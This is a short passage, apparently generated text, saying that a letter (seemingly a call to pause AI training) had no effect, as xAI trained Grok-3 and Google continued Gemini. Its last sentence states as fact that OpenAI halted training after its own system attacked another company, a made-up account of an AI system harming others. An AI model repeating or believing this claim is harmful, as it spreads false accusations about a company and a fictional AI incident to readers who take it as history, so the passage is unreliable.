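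The letter seems to have had no effect on training. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter's date, and the company went on to train Grok-3. Google went ahead with Gemini. OpenAI eventually interrupted its training after its own system had attacked another company.
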